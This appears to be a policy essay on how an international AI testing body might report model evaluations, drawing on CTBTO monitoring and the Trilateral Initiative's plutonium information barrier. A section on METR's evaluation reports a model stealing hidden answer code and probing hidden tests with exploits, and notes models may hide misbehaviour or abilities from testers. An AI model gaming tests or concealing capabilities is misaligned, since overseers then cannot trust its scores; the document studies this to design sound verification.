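A database of public information could still be a useful check on a testing body. Suppose a model passes the imagined cyberattack test with a 10% success rate, and security researchers then publish evidence that the version on sale succeeds far more often. Either the testers missed something or the developer gave them a weaker model, so the body would have reason to test the model again.

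## The test-ban data centre, which leaves judgement to states

The IAEA and the OPCW both turn laboratory results into conclusions, such as the identity of the nerve agent used in Salisbury. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) gathers evidence of possible nuclear explosions and gives all its member states the same data, but leaves each government to decide whether a rival has tested a bomb. An AI testing body could likewise send both rivals identical scores without a verdict. This would spare the body the most contentious part of the job, but only if the data were good enough for the rivals to reach their own verdicts.

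### From the stations to the bulletin

The 1996 treaty bans all nuclear explosions, however small. To detect them, the CTBTO is building a network of 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories that analyse radioactive samples. Of these 337 facilities, 307 had been certified as of February (CTBTO, 2026). Seismic stations measure shock waves in the ground, hydroacoustic stations detect sound in the oceans, and infrasound stations detect sound too low for people to hear. Radionuclide stations check the air for radioactive particles and gases.

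The state that hosts a station owns and runs it. Russia hosts 32 of the facilities. Robert Floyd, the CTBTO's head, told Chernenko in the interview *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»* that Russia withdrew its ratification of the treaty in 2023 but still sends its data to Vienna.

The data go to the International Data Centre, an analysis office at the CTBTO's headquarters. Its computers produce lists of events within hours, and its analysts check these lists and issue a reviewed bulletin. The centre also screens out events that look natural, or man-made but not nuclear. It gives figures for how well each event fits the agreed screening criteria, so governments can see which cases were close.

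Member states get all of this and the raw data free. But the treaty's protocol, printed in CTBTO's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2022), provides that final judgements on the nature of an event "shall remain the responsibility of States Parties".

The centre can still help a government judge an event. A state may give the centre its own screening criteria, which the centre must apply automatically to its regular bulletins. The state may also have the centre install the state's software, or ask the centre's experts to help identify the source of an event. The results count as the work of the state that asked, so a country with few seismologists can get expert help without the centre taking a side.

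### The North Korean test of September 2017

On 3 September 2017, North Korea set off an explosion at its underground test site and announced that it had tested a hydrogen bomb. The stations detected it at 03:30 UTC. CTBTO's *September 2017 DPRK Nuclear Test* (2017) describes what member states received:

| When | What the centre provided |
|---|---|
| Immediately | Station data; 36 seismic stations contributed to the first automatic detection |
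| After about one hour | The first automatic analysis |
| Within four and six hours | More refined automatic analyses |
| 5 September | The reviewed bulletin, which used 41 primary and 90 auxiliary seismic stations, two hydroacoustic stations and one infrasound station |

The centre first put the magnitude at 5.8 and later revised it to 6.1. Each whole unit of magnitude means ten times as much ground motion, so the revision roughly doubled the estimated ground motion. The analysts also narrowed the location to an area of 109 square kilometres that included the North Korean test site.

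They found that the event was "consistent with a man-made explosion", but would not call it nuclear without detecting radioactivity from it in the air. Stations had picked up radioactive xenon about 55 days after North Korea's 2013 test. This time they found none, and by April 2018 the CTBTO thought they were very unlikely ever to find any. Lassina Zerbo, who headed the CTBTO in 2017, also declined to guess whether the device was a hydrogen bomb, according to Reuters' *CTBTO says North Korea nuclear test 'much larger' than previous events* (2017).

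The UN Security Council, including the United States, China and Russia, did not wait for the xenon results. On 11 September it unanimously condemned the explosion as a nuclear test and tightened sanctions. The US Geological Survey lists the explosion as nuclear, with a magnitude of 6.3, although its *M 6.3 Nuclear Explosion* (2017) says that its earthquake centre cannot tell a nuclear explosion from any other kind. Governments also had North Korea's announcement, its five earlier tests and their own intelligence. The data centre's caution hardly hindered them, since nobody seriously disputed what had happened.

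The CTBTO does interpret its data, but it leaves to governments the conclusion that would amount to an accusation. Its data centre concluded that a second, smaller event eight and a half minutes later was not an explosion, and evidence of a collapsing cavity later supported this. The CTBTO also published an estimate of the bomb's power, which KGOU called an unusual move. It put the power at 100 to 600 kilotons, while independent experts estimated 120 to 160.

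### The dispute over a Chinese test

The policy had a harder trial in 2026, when the United States accused China on 6 February of having secretly tested a nuclear weapon near Lop Nur, its old test site, on 22 June 2020. Floyd responded the same day that the network had detected no event on 22 June 2020 with the characteristics of a nuclear test explosion. China's ambassador in Vienna promptly cited this statement in an interview that the Chinese Foreign Ministry (2026) presented as a refutation of the American charge.

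Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports that on 17 February a US official disclosed a seismic signal of magnitude 2.75 from a CTBTO station in Kazakhstan. Floyd then confirmed that the CTBTO's network had detected two very small events, 12 seconds apart. He said they were far below the roughly 500 tonnes of TNT at which the network can identify a nuclear explosion, so the data alone could not show what had caused them.

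Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, finds it unclear why Floyd mentioned the two events only in his second statement. The statements do not contradict each other, since an event can be too small to identify. But the first was much easier to quote as clearing China. A body that withholds judgement evidently has to be careful about its wording even when it reports finding nothing.

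NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. It estimated that the signal would correspond to an explosion of 3 to 15 tonnes, Osugi reports. The United States says China muffled the blast by setting it off in a large underground cavity. An American scientific review found that this can make an explosion in rock look 20 to 40 times smaller, according to *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026). If so, the true size could have been 60 to 600 tonnes. The data are consistent with both the American account and a small earthquake.

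### The vote to send inspectors

If the treaty were in force, the United States could ask for an on-site inspection. A request may rest on the network's data, on a state's own technical intelligence or on both. It would go through these steps:

1. The CTBTO's Director-General passes the request to the accused state within six hours and asks for an explanation, which is due within 72 hours.
2. The Executive Council, which has 51 member states, decides within 96 hours of receiving the request. At least 30 members must vote in favour.
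3. The inspectors arrive within six days of the request. They may search up to 1,000 square kilometres, no more than 50 kilometres across, for up to 60 days.
4. By the 25th day after the vote they send the Council a progress report. The inspection continues unless a majority of the Council, at least 26 members, votes to stop it.
5. The inspectors report their factual findings, and may attach any disagreements among themselves. The Council then considers whether the state has broken the treaty.

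The second step is the main political obstacle. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against, so 22 members can block an inspection without openly opposing it. North America and Western Europe have ten seats and would need 20 votes from other regions to approve one. Once the inspectors are at work, opponents need a majority to stop them. The Council can also make a state pay for a frivolous request, or suspend its right to make another.

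The limit on the inspection area could matter as much as the vote. In the North Korean case, the centre narrowed the location to about a ninth of the area that inspectors may search. Floyd's coordinates for the two 2020 events are about 59 kilometres apart, so no single inspection could have covered both.

No state can request an inspection yet because the treaty takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it, and nine have not. AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning to US* (2026) lists the nine as the United States, China, Russia, Iran, Egypt, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. Gungor's *UN chief says nuclear tests 'shatter trust,' wants global test ban* (2026) reports that 179 other countries have ratified the treaty, but their ratifications cannot replace the missing nine.

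The CTBTO has therefore practised inspections only in drills. The large ones were in Kazakhstan in 2008, Jordan in 2014 and Namibia in November 2026, according to Africanews' *Experts gather in Namibia for nuclear test verification exercise* (2026). In Namibia, organisers planted evidence in the desert for about 250 experts, some of whom played the inspected state. Such drills can test equipment and procedures, but not whether 30 governments would vote to inspect China or the United States.

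### An AI centre that sends scores

An AI version of the data centre would run agreed evaluations on both rivals' frontier models and send both governments the same data. In the imagined cyberattack test, which has a threshold of 30%, a model from state A might succeed in 56 of 200 attempts. The centre would report a success rate of 28%, with a range of about 22% to 34% to allow for chance, and leave the governments to judge whether the model is dangerous.

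Each state could give the centre its own criterion in advance, as the test-ban protocol allows. State A might flag a model only if the measured rate is at least 30%, while its rival, State B, flags any model whose rate could be that high within the margin of error. If the measured rate were below 30% but the margin of error reached it, the centre would report that the model met B's criterion but not A's, without choosing between them.

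This would make the centre easier to set up and harder to discredit. Its staff would not have to announce that an American or a Chinese model was too dangerous to release, so governments would have less reason to fight over who runs it. The centre might not need a treaty in force, since the CTBTO has built most of its network without one.

But the centre would be much more useful for warning than for enforcing a limit. If B only wants to know when to strengthen its own defences, it can act on its own reading of the score. If the agreement requires A to hold back a dangerous model, A will argue that a score of 28% is below the limit, B will argue that the true rate could be above it given the margin of error, and the centre will have no authority to settle the dispute. The two states could agree that 60 successes in 200 attempts automatically require A to hold back the model, but the count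 would then be a pass-or-fail verdict in effect.

### What the raw data give away

The CTBTO can share everything partly because a seismic record is fairly harmless. It helps a government estimate when and where an explosion happened and how large it was, but it reveals little about how to build the bomb. (Radioactive debris can reveal more about a bomb's design.)

The closest AI equivalent of a seismic record is the transcript of a model's attempt at a test task. If the centre sent transcripts to both governments, B would receive working attack methods from A's best model, and might also learn which instructions make it perform best. A would see the test tasks, and its developers could train the next model on them, so the centre would have to keep writing new ones.

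If the centre sent governments only the scores and kept the transcripts, it would be making judgements itself, because it would have to decide what counts as a success. In the institutes' first joint test, Singapore's team found the fault behind its low mathematics score only by comparing code and transcripts with the other teams. A government that had received only the score could not have discovered the error. Relying on scores alone is a bigger problem where graders must decide whether an agent behaved safely, since they often disagree.

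The centre could send an intermediate record with the outcome of each attempt, the time it took and the stage of any failure. B could then check the arithmetic and notice odd patterns, but would still have to trust the centre about what the model had done.

### Checking a score without the model

States can also check the CTBTO's work with their own instruments. On the day of the 2017 explosion, the USGS first reported a magnitude of 5.2, then 6.3, while NORSAR agreed with the CTBTO's early figure of 5.8, according to 38 North's *Sixth Nuclear Test Detected at Punggye-ri, Declared to be a Hydrogen Bomb* (2017). These figures differ a good deal, but with other agencies taking measurements, the centre could not have hidden the explosion or invented one without being caught.

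The test-ban treaty protects such independent checks by forbidding members to interfere with one another's lawful technical monitoring. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found such clauses only in bilateral treaties and suggest that a multilateral AI treaty that left room for this monitoring would be novel, but they seem to have overlooked the test-ban treaty as a precedent. Governments are still investing in technical monitoring. In September 2026 the United States set off an underground chemical explosion in Nevada to improve its ability to detect muffled nuclear tests, as Reuters' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* reports.

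Other countries can detect an explosion because it shakes the ground, but they have no such signal to measure when a developer evaluates a model inside its own building. If state A's model has published weights, state B can run the same test and compare the scores, and the arrangement works much as it does for earthquakes. If the model is closed and unreleased, B cannot rerun the test. B could test the product after release, but a low score might reflect the product's safeguards rather than the limits of the model.

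Having many stations also lets rivals rely on data from stations that the other side owns. If Russia altered the record from one of its stations, that record would no longer match those from stations elsewhere. An AI centre could likewise let A's own institute run the tests and send in the data, but it would have no equivalent of the other stations to expose a false record. Several teams could test the model in turn, but they would all depend on the copy that A supplied.

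A closed model is therefore more like the 2020 event, for which analysts depended on one station, than like the North Korean explosion. B could have its own criteria and excellent analysts but no way to check the score it was asked to judge.

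## Threshold verdicts or detailed findings

If state B cannot itself test state A's closed model, nearly everything it knows about the model's abilities will come from the testing body's report.

In the imagined cyberattack test, where the threshold is 30%, a model from A might take over the simulated network in 84 of 200 attempts, or 42%. The body could report that result in at least five ways:

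| Report | What B learns | What B can check | What B can dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Yes or no:** "above 30%" | That the model reached the threshold | Nothing in the report itself | Only the body's competence or honesty |
| **Level on a scale:** "between 30% and 50%" | Roughly how capable the model is | Whether successive models improve at a believable pace | The level, if the released product behaves very differently |
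| **Summary:** "succeeds in about four attempts in ten, usually with stolen passwords" | Which kinds of attack work | Whether the description fits the released product | The body's interpretation |
| **Full scores:** the outcome, time and computation for each attempt | How reliable and expensive an attack would be | The arithmetic and the margin of error | The number of attempts, the limits on computation, the handling of odd results |
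| **Transcripts:** everything the model wrote and did | The attack methods, and the instructions that worked best | Whether the testers graded each attempt correctly | Every grade |

MIRI's draft treaty, on the If Anyone Builds It website, would normally allow only a summary of findings to be shared. The United States and Russia once designed an inspection that would have revealed even less.

### The Trilateral Initiative

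After the Cold War, the United States and Russia had plutonium they no longer needed for weapons. They considered putting some of it under permanent IAEA monitoring so that it could never go back into a warhead. The IAEA's *Trilateral Statement to the Press* (1996) describes a meeting in Vienna on 17 September 1996 at which the responsible American and Russian ministers discussed the idea with Hans Blix, then head of the agency. The meeting began the Trilateral Initiative, which lasted six years.

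Some of the plutonium was still in weapon parts, and detailed measurements of a part can reveal how the weapon works. The two countries could have first processed the parts into a form that revealed no secrets, but this might have delayed inspections by decades, according to Shea (2001), who ran the IAEA's office for the initiative. They were also legally required to keep design secrets from an international agency, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids them to help other countries acquire nuclear weapons.

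The experts first looked for an instrument that could not pick up secrets. They found none, because every method they considered would have given something away if inspectors saw the raw data. They therefore decided to put ordinary, powerful instruments behind an information barrier, which measures something secret and releases only an agreed answer. For each sealed container, the machine would answer three questions with a green light for yes or a red light for no:

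- Does the container hold plutonium?
- Is the plutonium weapons-grade, with less than a tenth as much plutonium-240 as plutonium-239?
- Is there more of it than an agreed minimum?

A gamma-ray detector would identify the plutonium and its grade. The machine would combine those readings with a neutron count to calculate the mass. *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) specifies computers without hard drives, which would hold the readings only in memory that is erased when the power goes off. A separate device would cut the power if anyone opened the machine during a secret measurement.

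Three green lights would have shown that a container held a significant amount of weapons-grade plutonium, but not that it held part of a warhead. Shea explains in *The Trilateral Initiative* that the parties considered checking for warhead parts too, but this would have put more secrets at risk. Inspectors would have learned much less than the IAEA does in an ordinary inspection, but enough for an agreement about removing such plutonium from military use. An AI agreement could likewise attach duties only to what its test can show. For example, a verdict about a model's performance on a simulated network could trigger a warning without anyone having to agree that the model could attack a real power station.

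### How each side could trust the machine

The lights are useful only if both sides trust the machine that controls them. If Russia supplied it, the IAEA might suspect that it showed green regardless of what was in the container. If the IAEA supplied it, Russia might suspect that it recorded secrets. According to *Verification Is Possible* (Mayhew, 2021), the host country would use undisclosed methods to examine a machine supplied by the IAEA, and might reject it without giving a reason or returning it. If the host approved the machine, the IAEA would have to make sure that nobody had tampered with it in the meantime.

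Specialists call this the authentication problem. Inspectors usually test an instrument on a known sample of the material they want to measure. Here the material was secret, so they could use only unclassified samples, which might be quite different from it.

American and Russian scientists dealt with much of the problem by designing the machine together and giving it two modes, an open mode that displayed all its readings and a secure mode that displayed only the lights. Inspectors could check the readings in open mode by measuring a known sample, but this would help only if the machine worked the same way in secure mode. *AVNG Authentication Features*, by Thron, MacArthur and colleagues, explains that the designers ensured this by using two computers. One took the measurements, while the other controlled the display and registered whether the object was secret. Information could pass from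 the measuring computer to the control computer but not back, so the measuring computer could not treat secret objects differently.

*AVNG* (Smith and MacArthur, 2019) reports that the United States paid for the machine and the Russian nuclear laboratory VNIIEF built it. VNIIEF demonstrated it at Sarov in June 2009. The American observers had to stay outside the secure area, so they sat in a conference room and watched video of each morning's work in the afternoon. To check that the video was genuine, they asked the operators by telephone to smile and wave, and gave them unpredictable objects, such as an airline baggage tag, to show on camera. The observers also chose one of the plutonium samples for the operators to measure.

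Kondratov, Livke and colleagues report in *AVNG System Demonstration* that the lights were right every time. One kilogram of weapons-grade plutonium, for example, correctly gave two green lights and a red one, because the minimum was two kilograms. The operators also tested a decoy that gave off neutrons and gamma rays but contained no plutonium. When they opened a door or cut the power during a measurement, the machine shut down as intended.

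To test the secure mode, the operators disguised a known sample as a secret one by filling in a groove on its container. A real secret object would have been a harder test, but *Results of Gamma-Ray Measurements from a Recent Demonstration for Russian Technical Experts* describes how American scientists had already shown Russian experts that a similar system could measure one. Thron and colleagues do not claim that such precautions can give complete confidence. The IAEA, the only neutral party, would still have had to authenticate the finished machine for itself.

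### Why nobody put it to use

By November 2001, the United States and Russia were close to settling a model agreement for these inspections. But the Bush and Putin administrations were less interested in the project than their predecessors, and a separate deal on plutonium had drawn attention away from it. In September 2002 the three parties declared that the working group's task "has been fulfilled", according to the text published by the Acronym Institute. Each country still had to negotiate its own agreement with the IAEA, but those negotiations never took place (VCDNP, *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative*, 2014).

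Mayhew mainly blames the loss of political will. He thinks the parties could probably have resolved their other difficulties with more time. They had not agreed on how to authenticate the machine, what inspections would cost (one unofficial estimate was $10 million a year) or how to guarantee that the plutonium would never return to weapons. Shea was more worried about authentication. In 2001 he called it the IAEA's most challenging task, and in 2014 he still described it as unresolved.

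The dates support Mayhew on the politics, since the governments ended the initiative seven years before VNIIEF demonstrated a complete machine. But this also means that nobody found out whether the IAEA would have trusted the machine. Rockwood and Shea (2015), in *Nuclear Disarmament*, argue that states could still use the model agreement. Plutonium did not change between 1996 and 2009, but an AI body could not wait 13 years for its equipment because several generations of models would be replaced in that time.

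### What ten attempts can settle

An AI model may succeed at a task once and fail the next time, whereas repeated measurements of the same plutonium give much the same result. For example, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which Britain's AI Security Institute published in April 2026, describes testing Anthropic's model on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attack on the network takes 32 steps, from exploring it to taking it over, and the institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

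Anthropic then gave the AI Security Institute a later checkpoint, or saved version, of the same model. That version finished in 6 of 10 attempts, according to the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

The institute gives no margin of error for these success rates. Calculated exactly, the 95% intervals run from about 7% to 65% for the first checkpoint and from 26% to 88% for the newer one, so neither result shows whether the model was above a 50% threshold. With ten attempts, the testers would need 0, 1, 9 or 10 successes for the interval to lie entirely on one side of 50%. If the newer checkpoint kept succeeding 60% of the time, they would need about 110 attempts to show that it was above the threshold.

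The two results do not even show that the newer checkpoint was better at this attack. If both checkpoints had the same true success rate, a gap of at least three successes would occur about 37% of the time, by Fisher's exact test. The institute did have other evidence of improvement, because the newer checkpoint was also the first model to complete a second simulated attack, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

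Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, so more attempts would cost more. The institute found that performance was still improving at that limit and expected further gains beyond it. A verdict should therefore include the limit, as in "below 50% with 100 million tokens", because testers can't support the broader claim that a model "cannot do this half the time".

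The body should also be able to report a result as undecided. The agreement could require the developer to hold back a model whose result is undecided until the testers have made enough further attempts, which would give the developer a reason to pay for them. Otherwise, A could keep a model on the market by paying for as few attempts as possible.

### False alarms add up

A frontier model will probably undergo many tests, covering different kinds of cyberattack as well as biological weapons and other dangers. Suppose a safe model has a 5% chance of a false alarm on each of twenty independent tests. Its chance of passing them all is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Real tests often overlap, which would lower this figure, but a developer whose model faced twenty tests would still have good reason to complain.

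The body could reduce the false alarm rate of each test to 0.25%, which would keep the total at about 5%. It could get the same result by repeating any test that raises an alarm, using new attempts. It would then report "above" only if the model reached the threshold both times. The probability of two false alarms in a row is 5% times 5%, or 0.25%.

But repeating the test would also let more dangerous models through. If one test catches a dangerous model 90% of the time, two in a row will both catch it only 81% of the time. That may be acceptable when an alarm keeps a model off the market. It seems harder to justify when an alarm only obliges A to warn B, since a false warning does much less damage.

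### What repeated verdicts give away

A single verdict reveals little about a model, but B can learn much more if it may ask several times and choose the thresholds. For the model that scored 42%, five questions would be enough:

1. Is the score above 50%? No.
2. Is it above 25%? Yes.
3. Is it above 37.5%? Yes.
4. Is it above 43.75%? No.
5. Is it above 40.6%? Yes.

B now knows that the score is between 40.6% and 43.75%, a range of about 3 percentage points. Each answer halves the range, so five answers divide the scale into 32 parts. Eight answers can distinguish 256 possibilities, and 200 attempts have only 201 possible numbers of successes, so eight answers would give B the exact score even though the body never reported it.

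B could also learn from a single fixed threshold if the body reran the test every time B asked. Chance would put some results above the threshold and some below, so after enough tests B could estimate the model's success rate from the share of "above" verdicts.

Repeated testing would also help a dishonest developer. A model that really succeeds 35% of the time will score below the 30% threshold in about a quarter of tests with 20 attempts. If the developer may submit it five times and keep the result it prefers, it has a 76% chance of getting at least one "below" verdict.

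An agreement could prevent most of this with a few rules on when and what a state may ask:

- **Agree the thresholds before testing and use them for both rivals.** Neither state may ask about a new threshold once a result exists.
- **Keep the thresholds further apart than chance can explain.** With 200 attempts, the margin of error is about 7 points either way, so thresholds should be at least 14 points apart. Lines at 10%, 30% and 50% would meet this rule and give four levels.
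- **Test each version of a model once.** Answer any later question from the stored result, and treat the planned repeat after an alarm as part of the same test. A changed model, such as the newer Mythos checkpoint, needs a new test.
- **Count the questions from all friendly states together.** If B may ask three and its ally two, they can share their answers and run the search above.
- **Limit the number of separate subjects.** Yes-or-no verdicts on twenty kinds of attack would give B a fairly good map of the model's strengths and weaknesses, even if it never learned a score.

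Under these rules, B would still learn roughly when A's developers crossed each threshold, which is the information the agreement is meant to provide.

### The case for secrecy and the case for detail

Secrecy is the main reason to prefer a verdict. Besides showing B how to attack, a transcript could spread the method to every country with staff at the testing body, much as raw plutonium measurements could have spread weapon secrets through the IAEA. A verdict may also be less provocative, because B does not find out how far ahead A is.

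This argument is much stronger for transcripts than for scores. The AI Security Institute has published the number of successes, the average number of steps and the token limit for Mythos Preview, so officials in Beijing can read them. A score matters more when the model is still secret, since it may reveal a lead that B did not know about. There seems to be little reason to hide the score of a model already on sale.

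A threshold verdict can leave out why a model failed a test. The first Mythos checkpoint failed to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on the systems that control industrial machinery. The AI Security Institute explained that the model had got stuck in the ordinary office computers, so the failure did not necessarily show that it was bad at attacking industrial systems. A government told only that the model was below the threshold might have worried less about attacks on its power stations. The newer checkpoint later completed the simulated attack.

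Detailed findings also make errors easier to fix. Two early prototypes of the plutonium machine sometimes failed in secure mode but not in open mode. Langner and colleagues report that the designers spent a lot of time looking for the causes because secure mode gave no diagnostic information. They suggested letting the host country, but not the inspector, see error codes. A fault in an AI test might be harder to notice. If the simulated network broke down during half the attempts, the model would score badly and the body might issue a "below" verdict that looked normal.

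States can contest a detailed finding more effectively than a threshold verdict, but A and B will need different evidence. Persbo and Bjorningstad make a similar point about warheads. Inspectors may be able to expose a fake with some confidence, but they may be unable to prove that a warhead is genuine without opening it and revealing the design. With AI models, one transcript of a successful attack is enough to show A that its model can carry out the attack, although A needs the other transcripts to check the success rate. Failed attempts, however many, would not prove to B that the model cannot carry out the attack, because better testers might have succeeded.

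A bare verdict therefore works best when the test is reliable and the question is narrow, as with plutonium. AI tests are not yet that reliable, so it would be unwise for the body to keep only the verdict.

### Sealed evidence and other mixed schemes

The body could give both governments a verdict and lock away the evidence, which independent reviewers would open only in a dispute. Its staff would store the transcripts, grades and test software at the secured site in A. They would also give both governments a digital fingerprint of the files, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. If B later challenged the verdict, the reviewers would check the fingerprint, examine the evidence at the site and report only whether the verdict stood. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads (2025)* proposes a more elaborate way to exchange secret data in nuclear arms control, and cryptography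 might eventually do some of this work for AI.

The reviewers would not have to read much. The model with 84 successes was above the threshold of 60 out of 200, so the verdict is wrong only if the testers graded at least 25 failures as successes. In that case, reviewers who read a random 10 of the 84 transcripts graded as successes would have a 98% chance of finding at least one error. They could then read more to see how many there were.

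A "below" verdict takes more work to check. If a model had 42 successes, the verdict would be wrong only if the testers had missed at least 18 more among the 158 failures. If they had missed 18, reviewers who read 25 of the failures at random would have a 96% chance of finding at least one of them. This would catch bad grading, but it might not catch a developer that had submitted a weaker model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists making sure that testers have the correct model among the main difficulties of such tests. The sealed file could include a fingerprint of the model's weights, which the body could later compare with the fingerprint of the version on sale.

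Even if the evidence were sealed, B would still have to trust the reviewers, though it could help choose them. B might also challenge every verdict to cause delay or embarrass A. To limit this, the agreement could allow each state a fixed number of challenges a year, not counting those that succeed. B would learn little from a false challenge, since it would receive only another yes or no.

Scher and Thiergart also suggest that an AI system trusted by both sides could carry out evaluations, though they caution that this depends on favourable progress in AI. Such a system might also read the sealed transcripts and release only its conclusion, so that no person would see the attack methods. The two states would face the authentication problem again, because each would need to know that the other had not tampered with the system.

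A simpler scheme would give each government a different report. A's developer already has the model, so the body could give the developer the full scores with little risk to secrecy. If A disputed an "above" verdict, the body could show A a few of the successful transcripts and then stop using those tasks, since the developer might train its next model on them. B would receive the verdict and the number of attempts at first, then the scores once the model was on sale. The body could release the transcripts later, when better models had made the old one less valuable, but it would first have to remove any attack that still worked on real systems.

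## Who chooses the tests and sets the thresholds

Reviewers who open a sealed file can find out whether the testing body's staff followed the rules, but not whether the rules were fair. State A might accept every figure in the file and still object that its rival, B, picked the test. An agreement therefore has to give someone a decision right, the formal power to settle a question, on at least five matters:

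- **Dangers:** whether the agreement covers only cyberattacks, or also biological weapons and models that escape human control.
- **Evaluations:** which simulated network the model has to attack, and with what tools.
- **Scoring:** what counts as a success, and what to do with odd results.
- **Threshold:** why the limit is 30% and not 20%.
- **Changes:** who may alter any of these, and how quickly.

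A state can control a verdict without holding all five rights. If it loses the argument over the threshold, it may still get the verdict it wants through the scoring.

### Agreeing on the dangers

An incident channel is much simpler than a testing agreement, yet specialists disagree about what should count as an incident for the one that the United States and China announced in September 2026. Triolo told VOA that one likely trigger would be an AI agent getting into websites or other online resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The break-in at Hugging Face would fit Triolo's description but perhaps not Chan's.

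China's list of AI dangers is probably longer than an American government would accept. In September 2025 its most influential AI standards body released the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), the framework covers the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but also effects on jobs and the Communist Party's long-standing concern with the content of information. Washington is very unlikely to let an international body test whether American models write politically unwelcome text. Tests for weapons misuse look like the easiest place to start.

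The two states might also agree that the tests should cover loss of control. jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned in November 2026 that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. He adds that some may read this as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

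### One model, three scores

METR (2026), an American organisation that tests frontier models, tried in June 2026 to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The result depended on how METR counted cheating. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out how the hidden tests worked. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

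Suppose an agreement set a threshold of 40 hours:

| How cheating attempts count | Estimated horizon | 95% interval | Verdict at 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Below |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Estimate above, but the interval includes 40 |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given | Above |

METR does not consider any of these numbers robust. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several informative long tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR's tasks give reliable results. METR instead relied on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its competitors in software and research. That seems sensible, but a neutral body could do the same only if its rules let staff consider evidence other than the test, which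 would give the losing state more to dispute.

How cheating should be scored depends on the danger being tested. A stolen answer is no evidence that a model can carry out long engineering projects alone, but a model that breaks into hidden test files has demonstrated part of the hacking ability that testers are looking for. The states should therefore write a scoring rule for each danger into the agreement before anyone has seen a result.

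The same problem could arise in the imagined cyberattack test. Suppose A's model makes 200 attempts. It takes over the network by ordinary means in 50 of them and by exploiting a bug in the simulation in another 20. Its score is 25% if those 20 count as failures, 28% if the testers leave them out and 35% if they count as successes. With a threshold of 30%, writing this rule would help B as much as lowering the threshold to 25%.

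The wording of the task also matters, because METR believes that prompts and instructions influence how often models cheat. METR also warns that a model that misbehaves less in tests may have learned to avoid detection. A threshold for bad behaviour could therefore reward a model for hiding it. A threshold for ability seems safer for that reason, although models can hide abilities too.

METR also needed OpenAI's approval to publish its evaluation. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on confidential information. It therefore cautions readers against treating the evaluation as robust oversight. A neutral body could let a developer check a report for trade secrets, but it should not need the developer's permission to deliver a verdict.

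### Who should write the tests

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, an Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative study by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, covers this question in the most detail. It compares four options for a national government. The last column below adds what would go wrong with each option between rival states.

| Who writes the test | Advantages | Drawbacks | Problem between rivals |
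|---|---|---|---|
| A national testing institute | Security, independence from companies, access to classified information | Expensive; does little to build up outside expertise | The institute works for one of the rivals |
| An institute with hired experts | Specialist skills, easier oversight | Expensive; takes coordination | The same, and the experts may also work for developers |
| Outside groups with grants | Room for experiments; several groups can repeat the work | Less quality control and public accountability | The rivals may distrust whoever pays |
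| AI companies | Expertise, low cost | Conflict of interest | A company may favour tests that its foreign competitors fail |

The study lists eight numbered criteria for choosing among these, though its abstract gives the number as nine. Four concern the danger: how much specialist knowledge it requires, whether the work needs secret information, how urgent the test is, and whether the people writing the test have good reason to prevent the harm. The other four concern the method: how much access to the model it needs, its cost, the technical skill involved, and how easily others can verify that the test works.

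A government would first ask who can write a test, then which of those candidates are fast and independent. If a candidate is not independent, the government has to ask whether its own staff would notice a faulty test. Thurnherr and colleagues think government bodies should write tests of whether a model can give detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons, because such tests may need classified information and deep access to the model. For cyberattack tests that need only typed requests, they suggest funding outside groups and perhaps also requiring companies to write some.

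This is good advice for one country, where a public institute can guard against the companies' interests. Between rival states, the governments are also interested parties, so the biological test is the one an institute in A should not write alone. The criterion about verification still works well, because it hardly matters who wrote a test if both states can inspect it and try it on a published model.

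Thurnherr and colleagues also point out that interpreting a test's results may require extensive knowledge of how the test was made. A neutral body that accepted a finished test from B would therefore also need B's notes on it.

### Two states that each want to catch the other

Suppose the body has two tests, one for attacks on office networks and one for attacks on industrial machinery. State A's best model succeeds in 42% of attempts on the network test and 20% on the machinery test. State B's succeeds in 24% and 38%. Each government roughly knows these figures from its own testing.

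A would like thresholds of 50% for networks and 30% for machinery, which would hold back only B's model. B would like them the other way round. Say that each state values having its rival's model held back at 3 and having its own held back at −2:

| Thresholds for networks and machinery | Held back | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 30% | B's model | 3 | −2 |
| 30% and 50% | A's model | −2 | 3 |
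| 30% and 30% | Both | 1 | 1 |
| 50% and 50%, or no thresholds | Neither | 0 | 0 |

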